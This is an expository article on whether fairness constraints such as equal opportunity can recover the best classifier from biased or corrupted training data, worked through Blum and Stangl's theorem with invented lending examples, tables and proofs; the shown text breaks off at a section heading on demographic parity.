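# Can Fairness Constraints Neutralise Biased or Corrupted Training Data?

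## What would it mean for a fairness constraint to undo bias in the training data?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes. Lenders and employers use classifiers to help decide who gets a loan or an interview. Developers train a classifier by supplying past cases with known outcomes, and a computer searches for a rule that reproduces those outcomes. If the past cases misrepresent one group of people, the rule will usually be wrong about that group too. A fairness constraint adds a requirement to the search that the rule must treat groups alike in some measurable respect, for example by approving the same share of creditworthy applicants in each.

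Most researchers who studied such constraints wanted fairer decisions and expected to lose accuracy. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, instead asked whether a constraint could help a decision maker who cares only about accuracy. They proved that, under certain conditions, constrained training on biased data returns the classifier that clean data would have given. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, describe this as showing that constraints "can neutralize the effects of corrupted data", given specific assumptions about the bias.

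### Ordinary training and the best classifier

Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will repay. Each applicant has features $x$ (income, debts, credit history) and a label $y$, which is 1 if they repay (a "positive") and 0 if they default. Applicants belong either to the advantaged group A, whose data are sound, or to the disadvantaged group B, whose data are biased. Group B makes up a share $r$ of the population.

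The true distribution is the population on which the bank will use the classifier. The training data come from the biased distribution, an altered version of that population. Blum and Stangl assume unlimited training data, so the bias is not a result of small samples, and collecting more biased records would not reduce it.

Ordinary training, known technically as empirical risk minimisation, picks from a class $\mathcal{H}$ of allowed rules the one that makes the fewest errors on the $m$ training examples:

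$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq y_i]$$

What the bank actually wants is the best classifier, or Bayes optimal classifier, written $h^*$: the one with the fewest errors on the true distribution. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, restate the standard result that $h^*$ labels an applicant positive exactly when repayment is at least as likely as default, given the features and the group $g$:

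$$h^*(x,g) = 1 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \Pr(Y=1 \mid X=x, G=g) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Even $h^*$ makes mistakes, because two applicants with identical files can turn out differently. Blum and Stangl assume that each person's true label differs from the prediction of $h^*$ with probability $\eta$, independently of everyone else. This noise rate is below one half and the same for everyone. If someone repays when $h^*$ predicted default, their true label is still "repaid". They also let the best rule differ between the groups. If one rule suited both, the bank could learn it from group A's sound records and ignore group B's.

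### Three fairness constraints

In this invented example, 800 applicants belong to group A and 200 to group B, $h^*$ approves half of each group, and $\eta$ is 0.2. The first two rows of the table give the counts when the bank applies $h^*$ to the true population. The last row gives the counts for the same classifier after four in five of group B's repayers have dropped out of the records at random.

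| | Approved, repays | Approved, defaults | Refused, would repay | Refused, would default | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 320 | 80 | 80 | 320 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Group B, true | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Group B, biased | 16 | 20 | 4 | 80 | 80% | 20% | 30% |

The true positive rate is the share of actual repayers whom the classifier approves, here 320 out of 400 in group A. The false positive rate is the share of actual defaulters whom it approves, 80 out of 400.

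Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

$$\Pr(h=1 \mid Y=1, A) = \Pr(h=1 \mid Y=1, B)$$

Equalised odds requires that and equal false positive rates as well:

$$\Pr(h=1 \mid Y=y, A) = \Pr(h=1 \mid Y=y, B) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

Demographic parity ignores the true label and requires only that the bank approve equal shares of the two groups:

$$\Pr(h=1 \mid A) = \Pr(h=1 \mid B)$$

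Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. In lending, equal opportunity means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group, regardless of what happens to those who would default. Hardt and colleagues criticised demographic parity for two reasons. A bank can satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval percentages match. And when the groups differ in base rate (the share whose true label is positive), even a perfect predictor violates it. A perfect predictor always satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds, since its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group.

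In the invented example, $h^*$ passes all three on the true distribution only because the two groups have the same base rate and the same noise rate. Real groups may differ in either rate.

### Why a constraint usually costs accuracy, and when it need not

The usual argument that a fairness constraint worsens performance is that it removes classifiers from the set the search may choose from, and the best of a smaller set cannot beat the best of the larger one. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) applied this reasoning to pretrial release in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. They maximised public safety subject to a fairness constraint and found that, for several definitions of fairness, the optimal rule detains defendants above race-specific risk thresholds, while the unconstrained rule uses one threshold for everybody.

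Sharma and colleagues give formulas from which one can see where the cost comes from. Under demographic parity the approval threshold for a group moves from $\tfrac12$ to

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \pm \frac{\lambda}{2\pi_g}$$

with opposite signs for the two groups. Here $\pi_g$ is the group's share of the population and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the constraint bites. The smaller group's threshold moves further. Say it moves to 0.6. The bank then refuses applicants with a 55% chance of repaying, and it is wrong about them 55% of the time where approval would have been wrong 45% of the time. Everyone caught between the old threshold and the new one adds to the bill.

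This is all correct, but it evaluates the classifier on the same distribution used to define the constraint and the objective. The bank needs the classifier to make few errors on future applicants, not on its old files.

In the last row of the table, the records of people whom $h^*$ would approve now include 16 repayers and 20 defaulters. Refusing them all produces fewer recorded errors than approving them all, so ordinary training, which minimises recorded errors, refuses everyone in group B. Because the records are skewed, that rule makes fewer errors than $h^*$ on the 120 surviving records (20 against 24) but more on the 200 real applicants (100 against 40).

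Under equal opportunity, the bank must have the same true positive rate in both groups. Refusing everyone in group B gives a rate of zero there, so the bank must also refuse everyone in group A, whose data are sound. That raises the errors on group A's records from 160 to 400. Across both groups, refusing everyone now produces 420 recorded errors, compared with 184 for $h^*$.

A fairness constraint works by linking the decisions made about each group. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, show that without a constraint, errors in the disadvantaged group's data don't affect decisions about the advantaged group. A constraint makes decisions about each group depend on both groups' data. Sound data on the advantaged group can then correct the treatment of the disadvantaged group, but bad data on the disadvantaged group can also distort the treatment of the advantaged group.

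In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan raise the worry that their argument is circular, because they assume that the truth is fair, restrict the search to fair classifiers, and then report that fairness helped accuracy. They answer that many fair classifiers are useless (one that decides at random is perfectly fair), so assuming fairness makes an improvement possible but does not guarantee it. They add that enforcing fairness could hurt accuracy where the groups really do differ.

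Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, show that the choice of scoring data can change whether fairer models appear more or less accurate. They used a dataset of 856 school students that includes both people's predictions of how each student would do and the actual outcomes. They trained models on the predictions. The fairer models were less accurate when scored against more predictions of the same kind, but more accurate when scored against the actual outcomes. Only the labels used for scoring differed between the two comparisons. However, this is one small dataset, and the actual outcomes probably carry some bias too.

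Fairness and accuracy can also rise together because a model has better information. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) studied 26 million American property sales. In its simulated tax assessments, when extra property features made a model more accurate, the resulting taxes almost always became fairer too. These gains did not come from a fairness constraint, so they are not evidence that a constraint can repair bad data.

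### Two ways for constrained training to fail

The bank has no clean records; if it did, it would train on them. So it has to check its fairness constraint on the biased data. Constrained training then finds the classifier with the fewest errors on the biased data among those that pass a fairness test on the same data. Because both the error count and the fairness test rely on biased data, both can be misleading.

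Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, work out how the measured true positive rate relates to the real one. Write $\tilde{Y}$ for the recorded label. Within a group,

$$\text{measured TPR} = \Pr(Y=1 \mid \tilde{Y}=1)\cdot \text{TPR} + \Pr(Y=0 \mid \tilde{Y}=1)\cdot \text{FPR}$$

where TPR and FPR are the real true and false positive rates. If every recorded repayer really repaid, the second term vanishes and the measured rate is the real one. That is why the biased row of the table still has a true positive rate of 80%. If some recorded repayers actually defaulted, the bank is equalising a blend of two rates while believing that it equalises one.

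Recovery means that constrained training on the biased distribution returns $h^*$. Blum and Stangl point out that it can fail in two ways.

The best classifier may look unfair on the biased data, in which case the constraint rules it out. In the table, demographic parity rules out $h^*$, the classifier the bank wants, because it approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B on the bank's records. More data from the same source will not change this.

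The constraint can also fail when the best classifier satisfies it, if another classifier that satisfies it looks more accurate on the biased data. Suppose repayment in the example is harder to predict, with $\eta$ at 0.4, and each group has 200 applicants. As before, four in five of group B's repayers are missing from the training data. On the remaining records, $h^*$ makes 80 errors for group A and 48 for group B, a total of 128. Refusing everyone makes 100 and 20, a total of 120, and also satisfies equal opportunity because the true positive rate is zero in both groups. Constrained training therefore refuses every applicant. On the true population, this is wrong 50% of the time, while $h^*$ would be wrong 40% of the time.

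### What can go wrong with the data

Researchers have studied four kinds of damage, and a constraint that copes with one may do nothing for another.

- Missing examples (under-representation bias): people from group B drop out of the data at rates that depend on their true label, so that positives stay with probability $\beta_{POS}$ and negatives with probability $\beta_{NEG}$.
- Wrong labels (labelling bias): with probability $\nu$, the data list a positive from group B as a negative, as might happen when a résumé-scoring system learns from the past scores of a prejudiced hiring manager.
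- Wrong group proportions (subpopulation shift): group B supplies too small or too large a share of the records, but the records it does supply are typical of the group, a case that Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, examine.
- Deliberate corruption (malicious noise): chance picks out a fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples, and an adversary who knows the training method and the rest of the data replaces them with anything at all.

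Loans fit the first of these only loosely. Lenders train on the applications they granted because those are the only ones for which they observed repayment, as *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) explains. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) treats this as a missing-data problem common to lending and criminal justice. Blum and Stangl call this situation related to their model, which seems fair, but the two differ in how people are filtered out. A real bank filters applicants through past decisions based on their files, whereas in the model, whether people are missing from the data depends only on their group and true label, not on their other features.

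Wrong labels fit hiring better than lending, since a loan default is a recorded event and "unqualified" is often somebody's opinion. Such opinions can be hard to correct because, as Liao and Naghizadeh note, a firm that rejects a qualified person never finds out that the label was wrong. In the experiments of *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), even weak label bias meant that leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training set altogether scored better on equal opportunity than including it.

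### Three meanings of "works"

The claim that a fairness constraint works on bad data could mean that it improves accuracy on the true population, that decisions on that population are fair, or that the method withstands an adversary. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

The bank that refused everyone satisfied equal opportunity on the true population but had poor accuracy. A classifier that satisfies a fairness constraint on biased data may also violate it on the true population. Liao and Naghizadeh find that when the data mislabel qualified people in the disadvantaged group, classifiers trained under demographic parity or equal opportunity still meet those constraints on unbiased data, while classifiers trained under equalised odds violate theirs significantly. Recovering $h^*$ gives a fair classifier only if $h^*$ is itself fair, which depends on the population and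 not on the training method.

An adversary is harder for a fairness constraint to counter than either kind of bias in Blum and Stangl's model, because the corruption need not follow a fixed pattern that the constraint could exploit. Konstantinov and Lampert measure a classifier's accuracy and fairness separately, both on the clean distribution. They prove that in some situations an adversary can make any training method return a classifier that has optimal accuracy but is very unfair, so a bank that monitored only its error rate would not detect the problem.

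## How can equal opportunity recover the best classifier from biased data?

In the earlier lending example, equal opportunity kept the bank from refusing everyone in group B, because the bank would then have had to refuse everyone in group A too, which would have added many errors. When labels were noisier and the groups were the same size, the added errors were too few to prevent this, and the constraint failed. Blum and Stangl's main theorem gives the exact condition that separates these two outcomes.

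### How the model produces biased data

The model generates each training record in five steps.

1. Draw a person, from group A with probability $1-r$ and from group B with probability $r$. The features include the person's group, so a classifier can apply a different rule to each group.
2. Apply the best rule for that group, $h^*_A$ or $h^*_B$. The two rules may look nothing alike, but each approves the same share $p$ of its own group.
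3. Set the true label. It matches the rule's prediction with probability $1-\eta$ and contradicts it with probability $\eta$, which is below one half and the same in both groups.
4. Leave people from group A alone. For group B, keep a true positive with probability $\beta_{POS}$ and a true negative with probability $\beta_{NEG}$, and discard the rest.
5. Relabel each surviving positive from group B as a negative with probability $\nu$.

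Steps 1 to 3 describe the true distribution, and steps 4 and 5 turn it into the biased one. Because $p$ and $\eta$ are the same in both groups, the base rate, $p(1-\eta)+(1-p)\eta$, is also the same. This is a strong assumption, and the argument depends on it. The theorem allows very severe bias, with any $\beta_{POS}$ and $\beta_{NEG}$ above zero and any $\nu$ below one.

Missing records are dangerous because of the noise in step 3. Blum and Stangl point out that if $\eta$ were zero, everyone whom $h^*$ approves would be a true positive. No matter how many of them went missing, no remaining record would be inconsistent with $h^*$, and ordinary training would find it. With some noise, a minority of the people whom $h^*$ approves are negatives, and if enough positives disappear, negatives become the majority of that group in the remaining data.

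### An example with 4,000 applicants

Suppose there are 3,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B, so $r = 0.25$. Let $p = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.2$. Four in five of group B's repayers are missing from the records ($\beta_{POS} = 0.2$), nobody else is missing ($\beta_{NEG} = 1$), and all the labels are correct ($\nu = 0$).

| | $h^*$ approves, repays | $h^*$ approves, defaults | $h^*$ refuses, repays | $h^*$ refuses, defaults |
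|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,200 | 300 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Group B, true | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Group B, on record | 80 | 100 | 20 | 400 |
| Both groups, on record | 1,280 | 400 | 320 | 1,600 |

Among the people in group B whom $h^*$ would approve, the records contain 80 repayers and 100 defaulters. Approving them produces 100 recorded errors, and refusing them produces 80. Ordinary training therefore yields a classifier that refuses all of group B, because it makes 20 fewer recorded errors. But in the real population, refusing everyone in group B misclassifies 500 of its 1,000 people, while $h^*$ misclassifies 200.

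Under equal opportunity, if the bank refuses everyone in group B, it must also refuse everyone in group A. Compared with $h^*$, this removes 20 recorded errors in group B but adds 900 in group A, where they rise from 600 to 1,500. The classifier $h^*$ therefore does better, with 720 recorded errors in total against 1,600 for refusing everyone.

We still have to check two things. The first is whether the bank measures the true positive rate correctly, given that its records are biased. The second is whether any of the many classifiers between $h^*$ and refusing everyone does better than both.

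### Why the measured true positive rate is still right

In the recorded data, $h^*$ approves 80 of group B's 100 repayers, a true positive rate of 0.8. It approves 1,200 of group A's 1,500 repayers, which is also 0.8. Group B's true positive rate on the correct labels is the same, at 400 out of 500.

The numbers match because, in the model, a repayer's chance of going missing does not depend on their features, so the 100 repayers who remain are a random sample of the original 500. Any classifier approves about the same share of a random sample as of the whole group, and exactly the same share with unlimited data. Missing defaulters make no difference either, since the true positive rate is calculated only from repayers.

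Wrong labels have the same effect as missing records here. Suppose no records are missing but $\nu = 0.9$, so nine in ten of group B's repayers are recorded as defaulters. Of the 400 repayers whom $h^*$ approves, 40 keep their correct label, as do 10 of the 100 whom it refuses. The measured rate is 40 out of 50, still 0.8. The recorded defaulters now include mislabelled repayers, but the bank doesn't use recorded defaulters to measure this rate. This works only because no defaulters are mislabelled as repayers, so every recorded repayer did repay.

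Sharma and Deshpande observe that all this holds for every classifier, not only $h^*$. So a classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data exactly when it does so on the true distribution. Because the bias corrupts the bank's error count without affecting its fairness test, the bank can use the test to correct the count.

The same fact is useful outside fairness research. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) surveys methods for data in which only some positives are labelled, such as a medical database that lists diagnosed patients but not undiagnosed ones. Many of these methods assume that the labelled positives are a uniform random sample of all positives. Under that assumption, training a classifier to reach a given recall (the true positive rate) on the true labels is equivalent to training it to reach the same recall on the recorded labels.

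If the chance of losing a record depends on features, the measured true positive rate is wrong. Suppose the records keep 10% of the group B repayers whom $h^*$ approves and 60% of those it refuses. They then contain 40 approved repayers and 60 refused ones, so $h^*$ appears to have a true positive rate of 0.4.

### The theorem

Blum and Stangl prove that equal opportunity recovers $h^*$ if two inequalities hold:

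$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big((1-\eta)\beta_{POS}(1-2\nu) - \eta\beta_{NEG}\big) > 0$$

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big((1-\eta)\beta_{NEG} - \eta\beta_{POS}(1-2\nu)\big) > 0$$

Under these conditions, $h^*$ makes the fewest errors on the biased distribution among all classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity there (Theorem 4.1 in the 2019 version of the paper and Theorem 3 in the 2020 conference version).

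Both inequalities compare head counts from the records, with the two groups pooled. The first holds when recorded repayers outnumber recorded defaulters among the people whom $h^*$ would approve. The second holds when recorded defaulters outnumber recorded repayers among those whom $h^*$ would refuse. In the example, the bottom row of the table gives 1,280 against 400 for the first comparison and 1,600 against 320 for the second. The left side of the first inequality is 0.44. Multiplying it by $p$ and by the 4,000 applicants gives 880, which is 1,280 minus 400.

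The formula also separates the contributions of the two groups. The large bracket is group B's count, and ordinary training gets group B right only if that bracket is positive in both inequalities. In the example, the bracket in the first inequality is $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 = -0.04$, so ordinary training fails on group B. The term $(1-r)(1-2\eta)$, which is group A's majority for the right answer, adds 0.45, while group B's bracket, weighted by $r$, subtracts only 0.01.

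The first inequality rules out refusing everyone, which is the danger when group B's positives are missing or mislabelled. With $\nu = 0.9$ and nobody missing, the records for the people in group B whom $h^*$ approves show 40 repayers and 460 apparent defaulters. Refusing all of group B would now reduce recorded errors by 420 instead of 20. But refusing group A as well would add 900, so constrained training still returns $h^*$ even though nine in ten of group B's repayers have the wrong label.

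The second inequality rules out approving everyone, which becomes attractive when group B's negatives go missing. Suppose nine in ten of group B's defaulters are missing from the data and everyone else remains. Among the group B applicants whom $h^*$ refuses, the data then contain 100 repayers and 40 defaulters, so ordinary training approves the whole group and makes 60 fewer recorded errors than $h^*$. This raises group B's true positive rate to 100%. To match that rate in group A, the bank would have to approve every repayer there, and since it cannot tell them apart from defaulters with similar files, it would have to approve everyone, which again adds 900 errors.

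The bank runs the same constrained search whether positives are missing, negatives are missing or labels are wrong. Sharma (2026) stresses in *On Recovering Fair and Accurate Classifiers with Imperfect Distributions* that the method works without users having to know, estimate or correct the bias.

### A case where the constraint makes things worse

Now let the groups be equal in size, with 2,000 applicants each ($r = 0.5$), and let repayment be harder to predict ($\eta = 0.4$). Nine in ten of group B's repayers are missing ($\beta_{POS} = 0.1$), and everything else is as in the first example. The left side of the first inequality is

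$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times (0.6 \times 0.1 - 0.4) = -0.07$$

which is negative. In head counts, the people whom $h^*$ approves now include 660 recorded repayers (600 from group A and 60 from group B) and 800 recorded defaulters (400 from each). The defaulters win. Refusing everybody makes 1,100 recorded errors and $h^*$ makes 1,240, so constrained training refuses everybody.

The bank would have done better without the constraint. An ordinarily trained classifier would have refused everyone in group B but classified group A correctly, misclassifying 45% of the real population. The constrained classifier misclassifies 50%. All the additional errors fall on group A, whose data were sound, and group B gains nothing.

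With these group sizes and this noise rate, ordinary training needs more than two thirds of group B's repayers to be on record to recover the best classifier, while constrained training needs more than one third.

| Share of group B's repayers on record | Error of ordinary training on the true population | Error of training under equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Below one third | 45% | 50% |
| One third to two thirds | 45% | 40% |
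| Above two thirds | 40% | 40% |

The constraint therefore helps only when $\beta_{POS}$ is in the middle range. Above that range, unconstrained training already recovers $h^*$, and below it, group B's biased data outweighs group A's unbiased data. In the failing case, where $\beta_{POS}$ is 0.1 and $\eta$ is 0.4, constrained training would recover $h^*$ if group B made up less than about 37% of the population.

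Blum and Stangl call their theorem tight, meaning that one cannot weaken its conditions. If the first inequality fails, refusing everyone satisfies equal opportunity and has fewer recorded errors than $h^*$. If the second fails, the same is true of approving everyone. Sharma and Deshpande state that, in this model, constrained training recovers $h^*$ if and only if both inequalities hold.

### Why no other classifier can win

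The proof must cover every classifier that satisfies equal opportunity, not just the two extreme ones. Blum and Stangl take an arbitrary competing classifier and simplify it until only the extreme cases remain.

They first show that $h^*$ is in the running at all. Its true positive rate on the true distribution is

$$\frac{p(1-\eta)}{p(1-\eta)+(1-p)\eta}$$

in each group. Since $p$ and $\eta$ are the same for both groups, the two rates are equal. The bias does not change them, so $h^*$ also satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data.

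Within a group, any rival that satisfies the constraint can differ from $h^*$ by refusing people whom $h^*$ approves, approving people whom $h^*$ refuses, or both. A rival that does both is wasteful because it turns away people who will probably repay and restores its true positive rate by approving people who probably won't.

The 4,000-applicant example shows how to improve such a rival. Suppose that in group B it approves some people whom $h^*$ refuses and refuses some whom $h^*$ approves. If it instead refuses 100 of the people it wrongly approved (counting people before any records went missing), it loses 4 recorded repayers and 80 recorded defaulters. It can make up for the 4 repayers by approving just 25 of the people it wrongly refused, because repayers are four times as common among them. Those 25 appear on record as 4 repayers and 5 defaulters, so the rival keeps the same true positive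 rate and approves 75 fewer recorded defaulters.

In general, if the rival stops approving a share $\Delta$ of the group whom $h^*$ refuses, it must start approving a share $\Delta\,\eta/(1-\eta)$ whom $h^*$ approves. The recorded error in group B then changes, before weighting by the group's size, by

$$-\Delta\,\beta_{NEG}\,\frac{1-2\eta}{1-\eta}$$

This expression is always negative. Neither $\beta_{POS}$ nor $\nu$ appears in it, because the swap changes only the decisions on true defaulters and leaves the number of approved repayers the same, whether their labels are right or wrong. So even extreme bias against group B's positives cannot make the wasteful rival classifier look better than the improved one. The swap also lowers the error in group A, where the records are accurate.

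One can repeat the swap until each group has at most one of the two kinds of disagreement with $h^*$. The resulting classifier might not belong to the class $\mathcal{H}$ the bank may choose from, as Blum and Stangl acknowledge in the conference version, but this doesn't matter because nobody has to use it. The new classifier makes no more recorded errors than the original rival, so if $h^*$ beats the new classifier, it also beats the rival.

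Within each group, each remaining classifier either refuses too many people or approves too many, but not both. Refusing too many lowers the true positive rate and approving too many raises it, so equal opportunity requires the same kind of deviation in both groups. The deviation must also be the same size, again because $p$ and $\eta$ are equal.

The last step is to see how the error depends on that amount. If a classifier refuses a share $\Delta$ of each group out of the share $p$ that $h^*$ approves, its recorded error is

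$$\frac{\Delta}{p}\,\text{err}(\text{refuse everyone}) + \frac{p-\Delta}{p}\,\text{err}(h^*)$$

This is a straight line, so its lowest point is at one of its ends. In the example, $h^*$ makes 720 recorded errors and refusing everyone makes 1,600. Refusing a fifth of the people whom $h^*$ approves makes 896, a fifth of the way from 720 to 1,600. Errors also change linearly in the other direction, from $h^*$ to approving everyone, which makes 2,000. So it is enough to compare $h^*$ with refusing everyone and with approving everyone, and the theorem's two inequalities are those comparisons.

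### The same result from a price on unfairness

Sharma reaches the same conditions differently, using a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for constrained problems that replaces a strict requirement with a penalty for breaking it. The full proof uses thresholds on the probability of repayment, but the idea is easy to follow with the example's numbers.

Suppose the bank adjusts its error count by subtracting 100 times the true positive rate in group B and adding 100 times the true positive rate in group A. Group B has 100 recorded repayers, so approving one of them subtracts 1 from the count, on top of the error it avoids. Group A has 1,500 repayers, so the adjustment for approving one of them adds about 0.07.

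With this price, approving the people in group B whom $h^*$ approves is worth $80 \times 2 = 160$, against 100 defaulters, so the bank approves them. Approving those whom $h^*$ refuses would be worth $20 \times 2 = 40$, against 400 defaulters, so the bank refuses them. In group A the charge is too small to change any decision. The bank therefore chooses $h^*$ in both groups without a fairness constraint.

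Any classifier that satisfies equal opportunity has equal true positive rates across groups, so the credit and the charge cancel and its total is just its number of recorded errors. Since $h^*$ has the best total of all classifiers, it has the fewest recorded errors among those that satisfy equal opportunity.

Any weight between 25 and 1,125 errors would have worked. Below 25, the bonus is too small to make up for group B's missing repayers. Above 1,125, the penalty is so large that the bank starts refusing good applicants in group A. In the failing case with equal groups, group B would need a weight above roughly 567 and group A one below roughly 333, so no weight suits both. The two inequalities hold exactly when a suitable weight exists.

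### How much noise is safe

A bank that wanted to check the inequalities would need $\beta_{POS}$, $\beta_{NEG}$ and $\nu$, which it usually doesn't know. Sharma suggests that one could build a test for the conditions, but it would need a clean validation set or another way to estimate the bias. Blum and Stangl take a more practical approach and give ranges of $r$ and $\eta$ for which the constraint works whatever the bias parameters are.

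- If group B is at most a quarter of the population, any noise rate below one third is safe.
- If group B is at most a third of the population, any noise rate below one quarter is safe.

One can get these figures by assuming the worst. Suppose that nobody is missing and nearly every positive in group B has the wrong label. Then nearly everyone in group B whom $h^*$ approves appears as a defaulter, and the bracket in the first inequality is close to $-1$. Group A's majority still wins if $(1-r)(1-2\eta)$ is at least $r$, which gives

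$$\eta \leq \frac{1-2r}{2(1-r)}$$

If records are missing but no labels are wrong, the worst bracket is only $-\eta$, and the limit loosens to $\eta \leq (1-r)/(2-r)$. The table uses both formulas.

| Group B's share of the population | Highest safe noise rate, missing records only | Highest safe noise rate, missing records and wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 44% |
| 25% | 43% | 33% |
| 33% | 40% | 25% |
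| 50% | 33% | 0% |

These limits are fairly generous when group B is small. A noise rate of one third means that even the best classifier is wrong about one person in three. But if the two groups are the same size and labels may be wrong, no positive noise rate is low enough to guarantee recovery of the best classifier under every possible bias. Constrained training may still succeed in that case if the bias is mild, as it did in the middle row of the earlier table.

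The bank knows $r$ if it knows the make-up of its applicants. It can't use the share in the records, because people are missing from them. It can estimate $\eta$ from group A, where the best classifier's error rate on sound records equals the noise rate, but it then has to assume that group B has the same noise rate. The bank can't check this assumption if group B's records are its only evidence about group B.

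### Unlimited data and an exact search

Blum and Stangl assume that the bank has unlimited data and can find the constrained optimum exactly. They don't address how many records a real bank would need or how it would search for the optimum.

The assumption of unlimited data matters most when the bias is severe. In the example of 4,000 applicants, if only 1% of group B's repayers stay on record, the inequalities still hold comfortably, so the theorem still guarantees recovery with unlimited data. But group B now has only 5 recorded repayers, so its measured true positive rate can only move in steps of 20 percentage points. The bank would need far more records before the guarantee meant much.

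On a small sample, a flexible classifier can also satisfy equal opportunity by memorising records. With 100 recorded repayers in group B, it could memorise 80 of them, approve those and refuse everybody else in the group. Its measured true positive rate would be 0.8, as equal opportunity requires, and it would make 20 recorded errors in group B, compared with 120 for $h^*$. On new applicants, it would refuse nearly all of group B. The model excludes this by assuming unlimited data and a class of rules of limited complexity (finite VC dimension), so that no rule in the class can memorise the records.

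Exact equality is a further difficulty. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) shows that Lagrangian methods can handle equality constraints if the model is rich enough, but that equalities need stronger assumptions than inequalities do. In practice a bank might accept a small gap between the two rates, and constrained training will then use the gap. If the bank in the main example tolerates a difference of 5 percentage points, the classifier with the fewest recorded errors treats group A as $h^*$ does and lowers group B's rate from 0.8 to 0.75, which avoids about one recorded error. On the true population it refuses about 31 more people in group B, 25 of whom would have repaid, for a net increase of about 19 errors among 4,000 people. So a small tolerance does only a little damage here, at least with unlimited data. Sharma leaves to future work the question of how the bias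 affects the amount of data that fair training needs.

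## Which fairness constraints work against which kinds of bias?

Equal opportunity can recover $h^*$ because the true positive rate is the same on the biased data as on the true population. Other methods use other numbers, such as the false positive rate, the share of applicants approved, or the ratio of repayers to defaulters. Whether a method works against a particular bias depends largely on whether that bias distorts the number the method uses.

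Blum and Stangl compare the three constraints with reweighting, in which the bank counts errors on some records more heavily than others and trains without any constraint. The table shows when each method returns $h^*$ in their model, with "the inequalities" referring to the two conditions of their main theorem.

| | Positives missing | Positives recorded as negatives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, if the inequalities hold. The remaining positives are a random sample. | Yes, if the inequalities hold. Every recorded positive is a real one. | Yes, if the inequalities hold, for both reasons. |
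| Equalised odds | Yes, under the same inequalities. Losing positives does not affect a rate computed from negatives. | No. Mislabelled positives raise group B's measured false positive rate. | No, for the same reason. |
| Demographic parity | No. Group B's measured approval share falls. | Yes, if the inequalities hold. Nobody leaves the data, so approval shares stay the same. | No, unless positives and negatives go missing at the same rate. |
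| Reweighting | Yes. The weights restore the true proportions. | Yes. The weights restore the right majorities. | No. The two biases can cancel out in the ratio that sets the weights. |

Blum and Stangl consider demographic parity inadequate against both wrong labels and missing records. One cell in the table differs from their view, based on the calculation below, which uses their definitions.

### Equalised odds

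Equalised odds adds a test of the false positive rate. In the earlier example of 4,000 applicants, with four in five of group B's repayers missing, the records for group B contain 500 defaulters. $h^*$ approves 100 of them, or 20%, the same rate as for group A's defaulters. The missing repayers don't affect this rate, so $h^*$ passes the test.

If $h^*$ makes the fewest recorded errors of any classifier that satisfies equal opportunity, it also makes the fewest of any that satisfies equalised odds, because every classifier that satisfies equalised odds satisfies equal opportunity too. But the stricter constraint doesn't widen the range of bias that the bank can tolerate, because the inequalities are there to prevent refusing everyone or approving everyone from producing fewer recorded errors than $h^*$, and both of those policies satisfy equalised odds.

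Wrong labels are a different problem from missing applicants. Suppose there are again 3,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B, and $h^*$ approves half of each group, but $h^*$ is now a perfect predictor ($\eta = 0$). The data include every applicant, but the records list 60% of group B's repayers as defaulters ($\nu = 0.6$).

| | $h^*$ approves, recorded as repaying | $h^*$ approves, recorded as defaulting | $h^*$ refuses, recorded as defaulting |
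|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Group B | 200 | 300 | 500 |

The measured true positive rate of $h^*$ is 100% in both groups. Its measured false positive rate is zero in group A but 37.5% in group B, where it approves 300 of 800 recorded defaulters. Equalised odds therefore rules out $h^*$, even though $h^*$ makes no mistakes on the true population.

A relation from Sharma and Deshpande shows that this is not peculiar to a perfect predictor. Rewritten for false positives, it is

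$$\text{measured FPR} = \Pr(Y=0 \mid \tilde{Y}=0)\cdot \text{FPR} + \Pr(Y=1 \mid \tilde{Y}=0)\cdot \text{TPR}$$

$h^*$ approves a larger share of real repayers than of real defaulters, so recording some repayers as defaulters raises its measured false positive rate. Any $\nu$ above zero therefore breaks exact equality.

In the example, the classifier with the fewest recorded errors under equalised odds makes the same decisions as $h^*$ for group B. To match group B's apparent false positive rate, it approves 37.5% of group A's defaulters, about 560 people. Ordinary training would have refused everyone in group B and made 500 real errors, so equalised odds slightly lowers accuracy and moves the errors to the group with sound data. Equal opportunity would have returned $h^*$, which makes no real errors.

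### Demographic parity when positives are missing

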